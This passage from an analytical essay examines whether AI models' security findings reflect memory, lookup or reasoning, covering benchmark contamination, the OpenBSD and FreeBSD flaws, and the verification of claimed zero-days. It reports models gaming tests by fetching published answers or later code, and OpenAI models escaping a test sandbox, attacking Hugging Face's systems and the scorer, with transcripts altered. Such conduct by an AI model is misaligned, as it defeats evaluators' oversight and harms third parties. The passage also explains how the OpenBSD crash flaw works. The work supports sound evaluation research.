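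Their own figures look more consistent than that. All nine models scored higher on the older group at listing possible weaknesses, by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lower at writing working exploits, by 0.29 to 0.75. An average over all the stages would hide both patterns.

Neither pattern is good evidence about memory, because the groups differ in more than their dates. To gather weaknesses, the models planned web searches that an automated tool carried out. A flaw with a CVE number and an entry in a public database is easier to find this way than one discussed in scattered forum posts, and the models found only 17 per cent of the weaknesses without CVE entries. For the exploit task, the models received the details of the weakness, so memory could help less. The CVEs may also have been harder to exploit. One attack needed twelve parameters, and GPT-4o supplied four of them.

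The mixing is worst for the models with the latest cutoffs. Of the 94 weaknesses in Qwen-Plus's newer group, 83 had no CVE entry and only 11 were CVEs published after its cutoff. Claude 3.7 had 13 such CVEs. Leaving out the weaknesses without CVE entries would make the comparison fairer, but these groups would then be smaller than the ones in SEC-bench.

*Sifting the Noise* also tested the agent on five C and C++ projects whose flaws and fixes came 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The agent scored 95.5 per cent on F1, a measure that falls when a tool raises false alarms or misses real flaws. This is good evidence that the agent could do the job without having read about those flaws. The result can't show how much memory contributed to the scores on the Java collection, because the programming language and the kinds of flaw changed along with the dates.

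### The trouble with public test sets

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to search code for vulnerabilities. The researchers chose to evaluate it by looking for new flaws in real projects rather than on the standard public collections of flaws. They argue that these collections are freely available and therefore probably in the training data, so a high score may come from memory. They cite an analysis of software engineering tests in which models passed leaked problems up to 4.9 times as often as other problems.

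That figure is a maximum and doesn't come from security tests. Korda and Evron didn't measure how much their own models remembered, so their argument is a reason for caution rather than a finding.

They also point out that a model can sometimes get the answer without any memory of the test. The Juliet Test Suite, which has more than 80,000 artificial examples, uses file names such as "CWE89_SQL_Injection" that reveal the type of flaw. Korda and Evron describe similar patterns in the OWASP Benchmark. However, *Sifting the Noise* quotes a case name from it that is just a number, and the models in that paper could not tell from such names whether a case was vulnerable. Renaming the files would fix this problem but not contamination.

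Filtering the training data is a more direct remedy, though only the developer can do it. *MiST* (2026), which describes training a model for security work, notes that security tests often draw on the same public sources as the training data. The project's filter discards any training sample that shares a run of 13 words with a test. Together with other checks, it removed about 3.78 per cent of the samples. This figure measures overlap in one project's data and can't show how much that overlap affects scores.

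A filter that matches exact words also misses paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test questions.

Keeping a test secret doesn't solve the problem if the vulnerabilities in it are public. Angulo and colleagues use the term derivative contamination for cases where the test never leaked but the documents it was based on were already in the training corpus. An evaluator could write a new question about the picture library, store it on a machine with no internet connection, and still be testing a model that was trained on the CVE entry and the fix. Angulo and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields where this is common, because a flaw usually has to be documented before anyone can build a test from it. They had outside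 coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. Only 11 per cent mentioned this form of contamination, and none fully described what the evaluators had done about it.

Choosing test material that a model is unlikely to have seen helps for a while. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, gives several examples. Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, uses recent ones from 2022 to 2024. Another project avoided a training platform called HackTheBox because so many people had published solutions to its exercises. In the University of Illinois group's study of 15 known flaws, 73 per cent were newer than GPT-4's training cutoff, so about four were not. However, a model trained in 2026 may have dozens of solutions to a 2024 puzzle in its training data.

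Results on PrimeVul, a 2024 collection of vulnerable code from real projects, gave an earlier reason for caution about public test sets. Language models that had done well on artificial examples did substantially worse on it. Korda and Evron, citing PrimeVul and one other study, report that accuracy was on average 10.5 per cent higher on artificial collections such as Juliet than on real code.

Contamination could explain that fall, but so could duplicate samples in the dataset. Korda and Evron also cite a study of widely used vulnerability datasets, which found that between 20 and 71 per cent of the labels were wrong and between 17 and 99 per cent of the samples were duplicates, depending on the dataset. Suppose researchers train a detector on one part of such a dataset and test it on the rest. If the same function appears in both parts, the detector can score well by remembering it, even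 if the original training corpus contained nothing from the dataset. Removing the duplicates would then lower the score. Wrong labels can also inflate the score, because a detector can learn the errors and get credit for repeating them.

Real code is also harder to analyse than a short artificial example, so the fall in performance from artificial to real code reflects all of these causes together. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would have to compare flaws that could have been described in a model's training data with equally difficult flaws that could not, using accurate labels and no duplicates.

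### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with tools may not need to remember anything. If an evaluator gives it the old picture library and an internet connection, it can search for the CVE entry, or install the newest version of the library and compare the two versions. Even without a connection, it may find the fix on its own machine. Programmers usually keep a project's code in a Git repository, which records every change, and a careless evaluator may copy the whole repository, including changes made after the version in the test.

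NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation calls this solution contamination and has found it in its own tests. In one case, GPT-5 used a command-line tool to find a published solution to a Cybench puzzle and submitted the "flag", the secret text that proves a puzzle is solved. On the 40 puzzles NIST used, its reviewers identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models. Successful cheating of this kind appeared in at least 0.3 per cent of all Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, the figure was at least 0.1 per cent, and the agents cheated by reading or installing newer versions of the code.

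These rates are low, but they are lower bounds, and they depend on the models NIST tested and the tools it gave them. NIST notes that users of SWE-bench Verified also found agents searching the Git history for later versions of the code. Angulo and colleagues cite 2026 work in which scores fell once agents could no longer see later changes.

Memory and lookup need different remedies. Disconnecting a model from the internet does not remove what it learned in training. An agent with internet access can download a solution published after the model's training cutoff, so even a test published yesterday is exposed as soon as its answers are online. To prevent lookup, an evaluator has to disconnect the machine, delete the code's later history and any fixed copies of the code, and read the transcripts afterwards.

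*VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a software component is exploitable in the programs that use it, takes some of these steps. The agents receive a single snapshot of the code without the Git history. They can search the web, but the answers aren't there, because the project's own experts worked them out by hand. A CVE entry describes the flaw in the component but normally not whether a particular program is exposed to it. The method works less well when the task is to find the flaw, because the entry then contains much of the answer.

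Telling the agent not to cheat is a weaker measure. *Recall not reasoning*, by the security company Endor Labs, distinguishes remembering a fix from finding it in the Git history, on the web or in a fixed copy of the code. The company's prompt forbids agents to look for the fix and tells them to rely entirely on their own reasoning. An evaluator can check the transcript for forbidden searches, but a model has no reliable way to set aside what it learned in training, and nobody can see whether it has done so. Angulo and colleagues don't accept such instructions as a control, because the result would then depend on whether the system under test obeys them.

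Few evaluators report what they did to prevent agents from looking up answers. In 21 of the documents that Angulo and colleagues examined, the agent could obtain answers in some way during the test, and only one of these documents fully described the precautions. The coders often disagreed about whether this item applied to a document, so the count is rough.

Disconnecting the machine can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the closed environment of a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said the models had reached the answers there, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the program that scored the test. Angulo and colleagues use the case only to show that isolation can fail, since a single incident can't establish how often it does. The models' transcripts had also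 been altered, so in such a case evaluators need a network traffic log that the models can't reach.

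## Can a zero-day be found from memory?

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues argued that a model can't find a zero-day from memory, because its training corpus can't have contained a flaw that nobody knew about.

The argument has three premises:

1. No public text described the flaw when the developer collected the training corpus.
2. The corpus contained no private description of the flaw either.
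3. The model could not look up a description during the test.

If all three are true, the model did not retrieve a description of this flaw. But it may have retrieved a description of a similar flaw, or of the same mistake in another program.

### What the premises require

The usual definitions of a zero-day don't guarantee the first premise. Even if a flaw is unknown to the vendor and has no fix, somebody may have described it publicly, perhaps without realising it was a security problem.

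An evaluator therefore has to search for public descriptions directly and try to show that none exist. Even RAND's analysts couldn't determine the status of every flaw they looked up. A search under the product's name would also miss a description of the same mistake in a different product.

The second premise concerns text that was never public but is in the training corpus. A developer may train a model on conversations with users, licensed material or records of its earlier models' work. Those records are a particular concern if the developer uses its models to look for vulnerabilities. By April 2026, Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws that it had not yet made public. If it trained a later model on reports of those flaws, that model could appear to discover a flaw that it was recalling from the reports. There is no sign that this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, but only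 Anthropic can check.

The offline container that Carlini and colleagues used doesn't guarantee the third premise, because the model could still have read a corrected copy of the faulty code if there was one elsewhere in the same source tree.

All three premises can be true even if the training corpus contains the vulnerable code, as it probably does for open-source software. For example, OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a flaw dating from 1998 in its public code. The flawed code may well have been in Anthropic's training corpus, but if the argument is right, no text in the corpus identified it as flawed.

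Many programmers had presumably read that code without noticing anything wrong, so having seen the code does not mean knowing the flaw. Familiarity may still help. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as the Linux kernel, the main browsers and other widely used open-source projects. The software in medical devices and industrial control systems is much less familiar to them. Finding a new flaw in OpenBSD is therefore weak evidence that the same model could find one in an insulin pump.

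Carlini and colleagues also searched closed-source browsers and operating systems, whose source code a model is less likely to have read. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, then looked for flaws in it and checked them against the original. They report that this method found flaws, but none had a public patch at the time, so outsiders could not examine the results.

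### The OpenBSD flaw

The OpenBSD flaw is a good case for Anthropic's argument because nobody appears to have described it before. It concerns TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete. The sender numbers the data, and the receiver acknowledges the numbers that have arrived. If some data goes missing, the receiver can also acknowledge separate ranges, so the sender only has to resend the gaps.

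OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Suppose a machine has sent numbers 1 to 20, and the other side has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then contains one gap, from 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the system does two things in turn:

- It removes any gap that the new range covers. To cover the whole gap in this example, the range has to start at 11 or earlier.
- It adds a gap to the end of the list if the new range starts beyond the highest number acknowledged so far, which here is 20.

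The code for adding a gap attaches it to the last one on the list. If the system has just removed the only gap, there is nothing to attach the new one to, so the system tries to write to a memory address where nothing is stored, and the whole machine crashes. The bug looks harmless because triggering it seems to require a number that is both 11 or lower and higher than 20.

But TCP's numbers start again at zero after about four billion, so the system can't order two numbers by checking which is larger. Instead, it treats them as points on a circle and checks which comes first by the shorter way round. On a circle of 100 numbers, from 0 to 99, the number 98 comes before 3 because 3 is only five steps further on.

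The number 65 meets both conditions. Going forward from 65 to 11 takes 46 steps, less than half the circle, so 65 counts as before 11. Going forward from 20 to 65 takes 45 steps, so 65 also counts as after 20. The system therefore removes the only gap and then tries to add another.

This can't happen in an ordinary connection because all the numbers in use are close together. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was among the numbers in use, but did not check the start. That omission also looked harmless, since acknowledging -5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. Together, the two oversights let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

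Mythos Preview found the flaw during about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. OpenBSD added this kind of acknowledgement in 1998, so the flaw was about 27 years old. If someone had publicly explained how to crash OpenBSD machines this way, its developers would probably have heard about it and fixed the code. This supports the first premise but doesn't prove it. Carlini and colleagues don't mention searching old mailing lists for a description of the flaw, or checking whether a related system had the same flaw and fixed it.

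The model must have known about these types of mistake, since programmers have long written about numbers that wrap around, missing range checks and unexpectedly empty lists. But as far as anyone knows, no text explained that these mistakes occurred together in OpenBSD's code, so the model had to work out how one made another dangerous.

### The FreeBSD flaw and its older twin

A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is a much harder case. FreeBSD (2026) announced it on 26 March as CVE-2026-4747 and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Twelve days later, Carlini and colleagues described it as a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited by itself.

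The flaw was in the code that checks signatures on requests to NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. To check a signature, the code reassembled part of the request in a 128-byte area of memory. Fixed fields took up 32 bytes, which left 96 for data from the sender. That data could be up to 400 bytes long, and the code did not check that it would fit, so up to 304 bytes could overwrite whatever came next in memory.

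An attacker could use this to take over the machine. The advisory is inconsistent about whether the attacker had to log in first, but the note accompanying the fix, *rpcsec_gss* (markj, 2026), describes the attacker as unauthenticated. Only machines that had loaded a particular optional module were at risk, so Carlini and colleagues' phrase "a machine running NFS" is too broad.

The security company Rival Security then pointed out that the function was almost the same as one in MIT Kerberos, a widely used login system. MIT had fixed the same mistake there in 2007, as CVE-2007-3999. MIT's advisory (2007) supports the comparison.

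| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Function | svcauth_gss_validate | svc_rpc_gss_validate |
| Memory area | "rpchdr", 128 bytes | "rpchdr", 128 bytes |
| Most that the sender can supply | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Login needed | No | No |
| Mistake | No check that the data fits | No check that the data fits |
| Where the code runs | A server program | The core of the operating system |
| Published fix | 4 September 2007, corrected the next day | 26 March 2026 |

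Rival Security's account gives an MIT version number of 1.16.2, which seems to be a typo for 1.6.2. MIT's advisory and MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2007-3999* (2007), both list versions 1.4 to 1.6.2 as affected, and MIT planned to include the fix in 1.6.3.

The two functions resemble each other because both come from software written at the University of Michigan. FreeBSD doesn't seem to have copied MIT's code. The header of FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, the file with the flaw, lists Michigan's revision 1.27, from January 2002, while MIT's file lists revision 1.28, from October 2002. FreeBSD's developer therefore probably started from a slightly older Michigan version. His note on an earlier change, FreeBSD's *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*, describes that code as based on "an old implementation from the University of Michigan". The headers only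 record where each file began, so later borrowing is possible, but both projects most likely inherited the mistake from Michigan.

MIT had already published its fix when the flaw entered FreeBSD. Rabson (2008), in *svn commit*, announced the new NFS code on 3 November 2008, fourteen months after MIT's advisory. Anthropic's record of the finding, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, traces the flaw to a change made on that date. MIT had warned the makers of other programs that used its library, but FreeBSD was not among them because it had its own descendant of the Michigan code.

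By June 2025, FreeBSD's source tree included *svc_auth_gss.c*, a copy of MIT's corrected file. That version of the tree therefore contained both the faulty function and a corrected version of it, in different folders. If Anthropic put this version of the tree in the container, the model could have compared the two without an internet connection. Anthropic demonstrated the attack on FreeBSD 14.4 and listed several other affected versions, but it isn't publicly known which one the model searched. Each agent was asked to concentrate on a different file, which makes such a comparison less likely but doesn't prevent it.

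People also disagreed about which model had found the flaw. FreeBSD's advisory and Anthropic's record name only "Claude". *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, raised the possibility that it was an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In updates dated 21 April, the blog reported that Carlini had written to confirm that it was Mythos Preview. The dates fit, since Anthropic's staff had been able to use that model since 24 February and the company reported the flaw to FreeBSD on 19 March. But the evidence is still Carlini's word, as reported by a critic. Either model could have learned about a flaw published in 2007, so which one found it makes little difference to the question of memory.

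### Retrieval or research?

Despite that correction, flyingpenguin maintains that the training corpus contained MIT's 2007 fix and that the discovery "was actually just retrieval". The first claim is very likely true, because MIT's advisory includes the corrected lines and has been on the public web for almost two decades. Anthropic could confirm this by searching the corpus, but outsiders can't.

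The second claim goes further than the evidence. Anthropic has not published a transcript of the search. Its record of the finding doesn't mention the MIT flaw, but that omission doesn't settle the matter either way. The record is mostly an email that Carlini says he wrote himself. The email proposes making the memory area larger, whereas MIT had added a check on the length. If the model chose the larger memory area, that would be a small sign that it wasn't copying MIT's fix, but Carlini may have chosen it.

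Carlini seems not to have known that someone had caught the same mistake in another project more than eighteen years earlier. He told FreeBSD that he felt uneasy about the report because the mistake "feels like something that would have been caught".

A model that remembered MIT's advisory perfectly could have known what to look for, and possibly how serious the mistake was. It would still have had to notice that a function with a different name, in a different system, did the same job. It would then have had to read FreeBSD's version to see that the check was missing, because it couldn't have learned that from the advisory.

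Memory also isn't needed to explain the discovery. Copying up to 400 bytes into a smaller space without checking the length is one of the best-known mistakes in programming, and flyingpenguin stresses that other models, some of them small, detected the flaw in later tests. If the flaw is that easy to detect, Mythos Preview may have found it without recalling it. The blog's claim that almost any model can find the flaw is compatible with its claim that Mythos Preview retrieved the answer, but it weakens the case for retrieval.

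The model also didn't need to remember where the flaw was. According to flyingpenguin's account of his emails, Carlini only replaced Linux with FreeBSD in an existing scaffold, although the blog also says that a person chose to point the model at this particular part of FreeBSD. The scaffold first had the model rate every file for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started agents on the most promising ones. Code that handles logins or reads data from the internet gets a high rating, so an agent would probably have reached this file early even if the model had never read about MIT Kerberos.

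If the model did recognise MIT's old mistake, it did what many human researchers do on purpose when they look for variants of a known flaw. A variant has the same cause as the known flaw but appears in other code or elsewhere in the same code. Researchers look for variants when a new flaw becomes public, because the programmer who made the mistake may have repeated it and others may have copied it. Carlini and colleagues attribute their model's success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and remark that most human researchers also reuse known kinds of flaw.

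Variants make up a large share of the zero-days that attackers use. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, judged that six of the 24 known to have been exploited in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. These numbers are small, but refusing to count variants as real discoveries would mean dismissing a quarter of the zero-days in the first count and at least half in the second.

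Many of Project Zero's variants existed because the first patch was incomplete. MIT's first patch for CVE-2007-3999 was also incomplete and still allowed 32 bytes too many, presumably because it didn't account for the fixed fields already in the memory area. Three people found the remaining problem, and MIT published a corrected patch the next day. The three knew exactly where to look, but they still had to work out what was wrong rather than remember it.

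The FreeBSD case differs from most of Project Zero's variants because the two flaws were in separate projects. Someone had to connect them, and for 17 years nobody did so publicly. The delay may just mean that few people looked, though it is often taken as a sign that the flaw was hard to find. The module was optional, and anyone who considered checking the code may have assumed that somebody else had done it. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that a model can examine nearly every important file, including those a person would skip for this reason. So the 17-year delay is better evidence of the model's thoroughness than of its insight.

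The three premises may therefore all be true of CVE-2026-4747, as long as the container had no corrected copy of the code. No public text is known to have described the flaw in FreeBSD, although MIT had described a matching flaw in detail. If the premises are true, Anthropic's argument shows that the model didn't retrieve a description of the FreeBSD flaw, but it can't show that the model worked out the mistake without help from MIT's advisory.

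### A scale of novelty

Both of these flaws are called zero-days, but they differ greatly. One way to compare them is by how much of each discovery an older text could have supplied. The table lists kinds of findings from least to most novel.

| Kind of finding | Example | What an older text could supply | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same flaw in copied or inherited code | CVE-2026-4747 | The mistake, its consequences and a fix | Search public code for similar functions, and see whether any has been corrected |
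| A flaw left by an incomplete fix | The 32 bytes that MIT's first patch missed | The exact place to look | Compare the code with earlier fixes to the same lines |
| The same mistake in independently written code | A second picture library whose programmers also forgot to check the width | The kind of mistake and the task during which people make it | Rule out a shared origin, then look for published flaws in programs that do the same job |
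| A known kind of flaw in a new setting | The FFmpeg flaw described below | A general idea of what can go wrong | Find the closest published flaw and ask experts how far it would have helped |
| Known mistakes in a new combination | The OpenBSD flaw | Each mistake, but not how they interact | Correct one of the mistakes and see whether the model still reports a crash |
| A new kind of flaw | SQL injection, when someone first described it in the late 1990s | Only background knowledge | Ask experts whether any earlier flaw works in the same way |

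FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, divides each frame into slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It marks empty places with the number 65,535, which is higher than any slice number in an ordinary video. But a specially made frame can have so many slices that one of them gets this number. The program then treats an empty place as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Programmers have long known that a number reserved for a special meaning can also turn up as a real value. According to Carlini and colleagues, the underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite made it exploitable.

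The boundaries between the rows are blurry. FreeBSD's developer had made many changes to the Michigan code, so CVE-2026-4747 isn't a perfect example of copying. The second copy of the faulty function, which Anthropic found in a FreeBSD library and reported at the same time, is a purer example. The OpenBSD flaw would also move to the first row if somebody found that another system had once fixed the same code.

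The scale doesn't measure how dangerous a flaw is or how hard it is to find. CVE-2026-4747 is in the first row but could give an attacker full control of a server, while the more novel OpenBSD flaw could only crash the machine. Finding an old mistake in an unfamiliar system with millions of lines of code can also take more work than noticing an original one in a short program.

Searching for similar code and older descriptions shows what a model could have remembered. To find out whether it did, evaluators have to experiment on the model. They could first ask it, without giving it any tools or code, what it knows about CVE-2007-3999 and which other systems contain related code. If it answered that FreeBSD's version lacks the check, that would be strong evidence of retrieval. A wrong answer would prove less, because a model may recognise a function that it couldn't describe from memory.

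A better experiment would disguise the code. An evaluator could rename the function and its variables, change the sizes of the memory area and the limit, and rearrange the lines without removing the flaw. If the model then found the flaw less often, it may have been relying on recognition, but the changes could also have made the code harder to read. To allow for this, the evaluator should disguise the OpenBSD flaw in the same way and check whether the success rate falls further for the FreeBSD flaw.

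If the disguise cut the success rate from 60 to 30 per cent, the evaluator would need to run each version 40 to 50 times to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The experiment would also have to use Mythos Preview or another model trained before March 2026, since newer models' training data may describe both flaws.

An evaluator could also use MIT's corrected file, giving the model the faulty and corrected functions separately, with the same names and layout, and asking whether each is safe. A model that only recognised the old flaw by its appearance would tend to report both functions, while one that followed what the code does would report only the function without the length check. The test would again need many runs, and a model could still answer correctly by remembering both versions.

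Anthropic has the training data, so it could search it for MIT's advisory and for other copies of the function. In principle, it could also train a second model without this material and compare the two, but that would be very expensive for a large model, and it would be hard to remove every discussion of such a well-known kind of mistake.

No experiment of this sort can establish that a kind of flaw is new. Experts would have to compare it with everything they know, and they might disagree. Carlini and colleagues do not claim that Mythos Preview found a new kind of flaw. They describe the individual flaws and the ways the model combined them as new, but the underlying attack techniques as well understood.

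## How is a claimed zero-day checked?

A company that announces a zero-day found by its model is claiming that the flaw exists, that it matters for security, that nobody had reported it before, and that the model found it. Anyone who has the program and a proof of concept can check that the flaw exists, but checking that the model found it depends on records that only the company has.

### Anthropic's procedure

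Anthropic has described its checks in some detail. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues gave these steps for Claude Mythos Preview:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in an offline container.
2. The model rates each file for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, from 1 (for instance, a file that only defines constants) to 5.
3. The researchers start agents on different files, beginning with the highest rated. The prompt is one paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability.
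4. Each agent reads the code, guesses what could go wrong and runs the program to test its guesses. It either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing the problem.
5. Another agent, running the same model, receives the report and has to confirm that it is "real and interesting". This removes flaws that are genuine but affect almost nobody.
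6. Anthropic sorts the remaining reports and sends the most severe to outside security professionals, who check them by hand.
7. The maintainer receives the reports that pass.

The second agent is useful for filtering reports, but it isn't a reliable independent check because it may repeat the mistake that produced the report. Much therefore depends on the human reviewers. In April, they checked every report before it went out, and Anthropic promised to announce any change to this practice in advance.

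Many flaws are now reported without outside review. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November. Six security firms review findings for the company, but 3,225 of the reports, or 63 per cent, went out without that review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may include false positives.

### Is the flaw real?

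Suppose a model reports the missing width check in the invented picture library. A reviewer can test this claim without trusting the model's explanation. The reviewer rebuilds the library with AddressSanitizer, which checks memory accesses and surrounds each memory area with a forbidden zone, then opens the picture the model made to trigger the flaw. If the library writes past the end of its memory area, the program stops and prints the line responsible. If the flaw doesn't exist, the picture triggers no error.

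Carlini and colleagues say that such tools perfectly separate real memory bugs from imagined ones. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 112 bugs that they reported to Firefox, and all were real. If those were a fair sample of such reports, the false-positive rate would very likely be below 3 per cent. But the sample includes only the reports that Anthropic chose to send, and it comes from a different model.

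A sanitizer also detects an illegal memory access only under the conditions of the test. The agent may have called an internal function with values that the real program never uses, or even changed the program. A reviewer should therefore test an unmodified copy with input that an attacker could really supply. According to Anthropic's record, Carlini did this for the FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, by attacking a standard copy of FreeBSD from another machine and then logging in as its administrator.

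Logic flaws can't be confirmed by looking for a crash or an illegal memory access, because a program may do exactly what its programmer wrote and still let the wrong person in. To check for one, somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

Some claimed zero-days are easy to check. If a stranger can log in as the administrator without a password, nearly everyone will agree that something is wrong, and a reviewer can demonstrate it. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw of this kind in the chat program Rocket.Chat. A case in Linux is harder. The kernel loads at a random memory address so that attackers can't tell where its code is, but Mythos Preview found a place where the kernel, by design, reveals one of its addresses to ordinary programs. A reviewer therefore needs to know why the developers allowed this and whether they had considered the risk.

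Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for logic flaws. For these, the best evidence available is usually a demonstration of the flaw and the maintainer's view of how the software is meant to behave.

### How common are false alarms?

In April, Anthropic emphasised that its reviewers had given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they examined. Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected on Schneier on Security that nobody outside the company knew how often the model had flagged sound code, which this figure doesn't show. They cited research on similar models, which caught nearly every real bug but also reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that was already correct. Skilled people still need to sort the output of a model like that, even if its best discoveries are impressive.

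Figures on the dashboard now address part of the objection. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed, or 94.2 per cent. However, the reviewed candidates aren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look severe.

The other 31,590 candidates could include a much higher share of false ones. Across all the candidates, the share that are real could range from 16 per cent, if all of these were false, to 99 per cent, if all were real. Neither extreme is plausible, but the reviews alone can't narrow the range. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the firms would need to review a random sample of around 400 candidates, drawn before any filtering.

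There is also some dispute about the confirmed share. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Nearly five months after Project Glasswing began, it listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This made him doubt the confirmation rate, which was then 91.4 per cent.

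That comparison is weak evidence of false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, duplicated a known issue, or was edited and given a new entry. Until Anthropic reveals a finding, the public entry doesn't give the reason, so outsiders can't tell how many withdrawn findings were wrong.

A Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gives a better reason for caution. Of the five findings the model reported, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described the results in a May 2026 post, which Garrity summarises.

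If 94 per cent of the model's reports on curl were normally correct, only about two in a thousand scans with five reports would include three or more false ones. The rate for curl was therefore probably lower than 94 per cent. But curl is one of the most thoroughly examined open-source projects, and false alarms make up a larger share of the reports when there are fewer real flaws to find.

Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of flawed functions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. In a program with 1,000 functions, 100 of them flawed, it produces 90 correct reports and 9 false ones. In a second program of the same size with only 10 flawed functions, it produces 9 correct reports and about 10 false ones. The model's error rates are the same in both programs, but about half of its reports on the second are wrong.

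So curl's result doesn't contradict the 94.2 per cent, and neither figure can be applied to every project. The scan also can't show how many real flaws the model missed.

### Does the flaw matter?

A working exploit against the software as people normally run it is the strongest evidence that a flaw matters. Even experts can misjudge severity from the code alone. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw because the kernel has a defence against this kind of attack. The defence places a secret value beside a memory area, and that value changes if data overflows the area. The attempt to write an exploit revealed that the compiler had left this defence out of the faulty function.

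Sanitizers can understate a flaw too. One reported only that the Linux kernel was reading outside a memory area, because it flags the first illegal access. The kernel then wrote to the same place, and that write was far more useful to an attacker.

Without an exploit, people have to estimate a flaw's severity, and they often disagree. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10. jericho.blog's *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026) complains that Anthropic didn't name the system behind its April ratings. This matters because the same flaw can score 5.0 under CVSS version 2 and 9.8 under version 3. The blog also objects to the reassurance that 98 per cent of the 198 ratings were within one level of the reviewers', because a one-level drop from critical to high is large.

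Later figures support that complaint. By November, outside firms had rated 1,868 of the findings on Anthropic's ledger. Their ratings matched Claude's exactly for 88.0 per cent of these, almost the same share as in April, but agreement was much lower for the flaws Claude considered most serious.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms agreed | Firms rated it lower | Firms rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
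| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | n/a |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | n/a | 7 |

The overall rate is high mainly because the firms and Claude both rated most of the findings high. The firms rated 189 findings critical, while Claude rated 302 critical. In April, Carlini and colleagues had estimated from the 198 reviews that Anthropic held over a thousand more critical flaws. If Claude's ratings of those flaws were as inflated as in the later figures, the true number would be considerably smaller.

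Maintainers judged the findings even more harshly. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5 per cent critical or high, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Anthropic points out that part of the gap may come from project-specific rules that weren't available to the model. The maintainers' ratings are therefore a better guide to how much a flaw matters in practice, though maintainers may also have reasons to play down a problem.

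People also disagree about whether a bug that nobody can exploit is a vulnerability. Mythos Preview found many memory flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's other defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. According to jericho.blog, such bugs aren't vulnerabilities, because the attacker gains nothing.

This seems too strict, because in nearly a dozen other cases the model combined two to four Linux flaws into a successful attack, and many of those flaws would have been of little use alone. One model's failure to exploit a flaw also doesn't prove that a better attacker would fail. Still, a high rating for an unexploited flaw needs an argument about what an attacker could do with it.

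### Was the flaw already known?

Nobody can prove that a flaw was unknown to everyone. A checker can only search the places where an earlier report would probably be.

| Where to look | What it may reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The latest source code | A fix that isn't in any release yet | A fix to the same code in another project |
| The issue tracker | An earlier report, perhaps of an ordinary crash | Reports that the project keeps private |
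| Mailing lists and blogs | A description by someone who didn't see the security problem | A description in different words or under another product's name |
| CVE entries and advisories | A catalogued flaw with the same cause | The many flaws that have no entry |
| The maintainer's private reports | Someone else who reported it first | Anyone who found it and kept quiet |

Anyone can search the public sources, but only the maintainer can check the private reports. A checker should also compare causes rather than symptoms, because one faulty line can crash a program in several places and produce reports that look unrelated.

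The date of a report shows only whether the maintainer learned anything new, not whether the model could have remembered the flaw. Garrity found 18 revealed flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those reports weren't news to the maintainers, but the flaws may have been unknown when the model found them, since findings often wait months for review.

Anthropic's 94.2 per cent therefore includes real bugs that someone had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it is not the share of findings that were zero-days. In November, the company also lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings.

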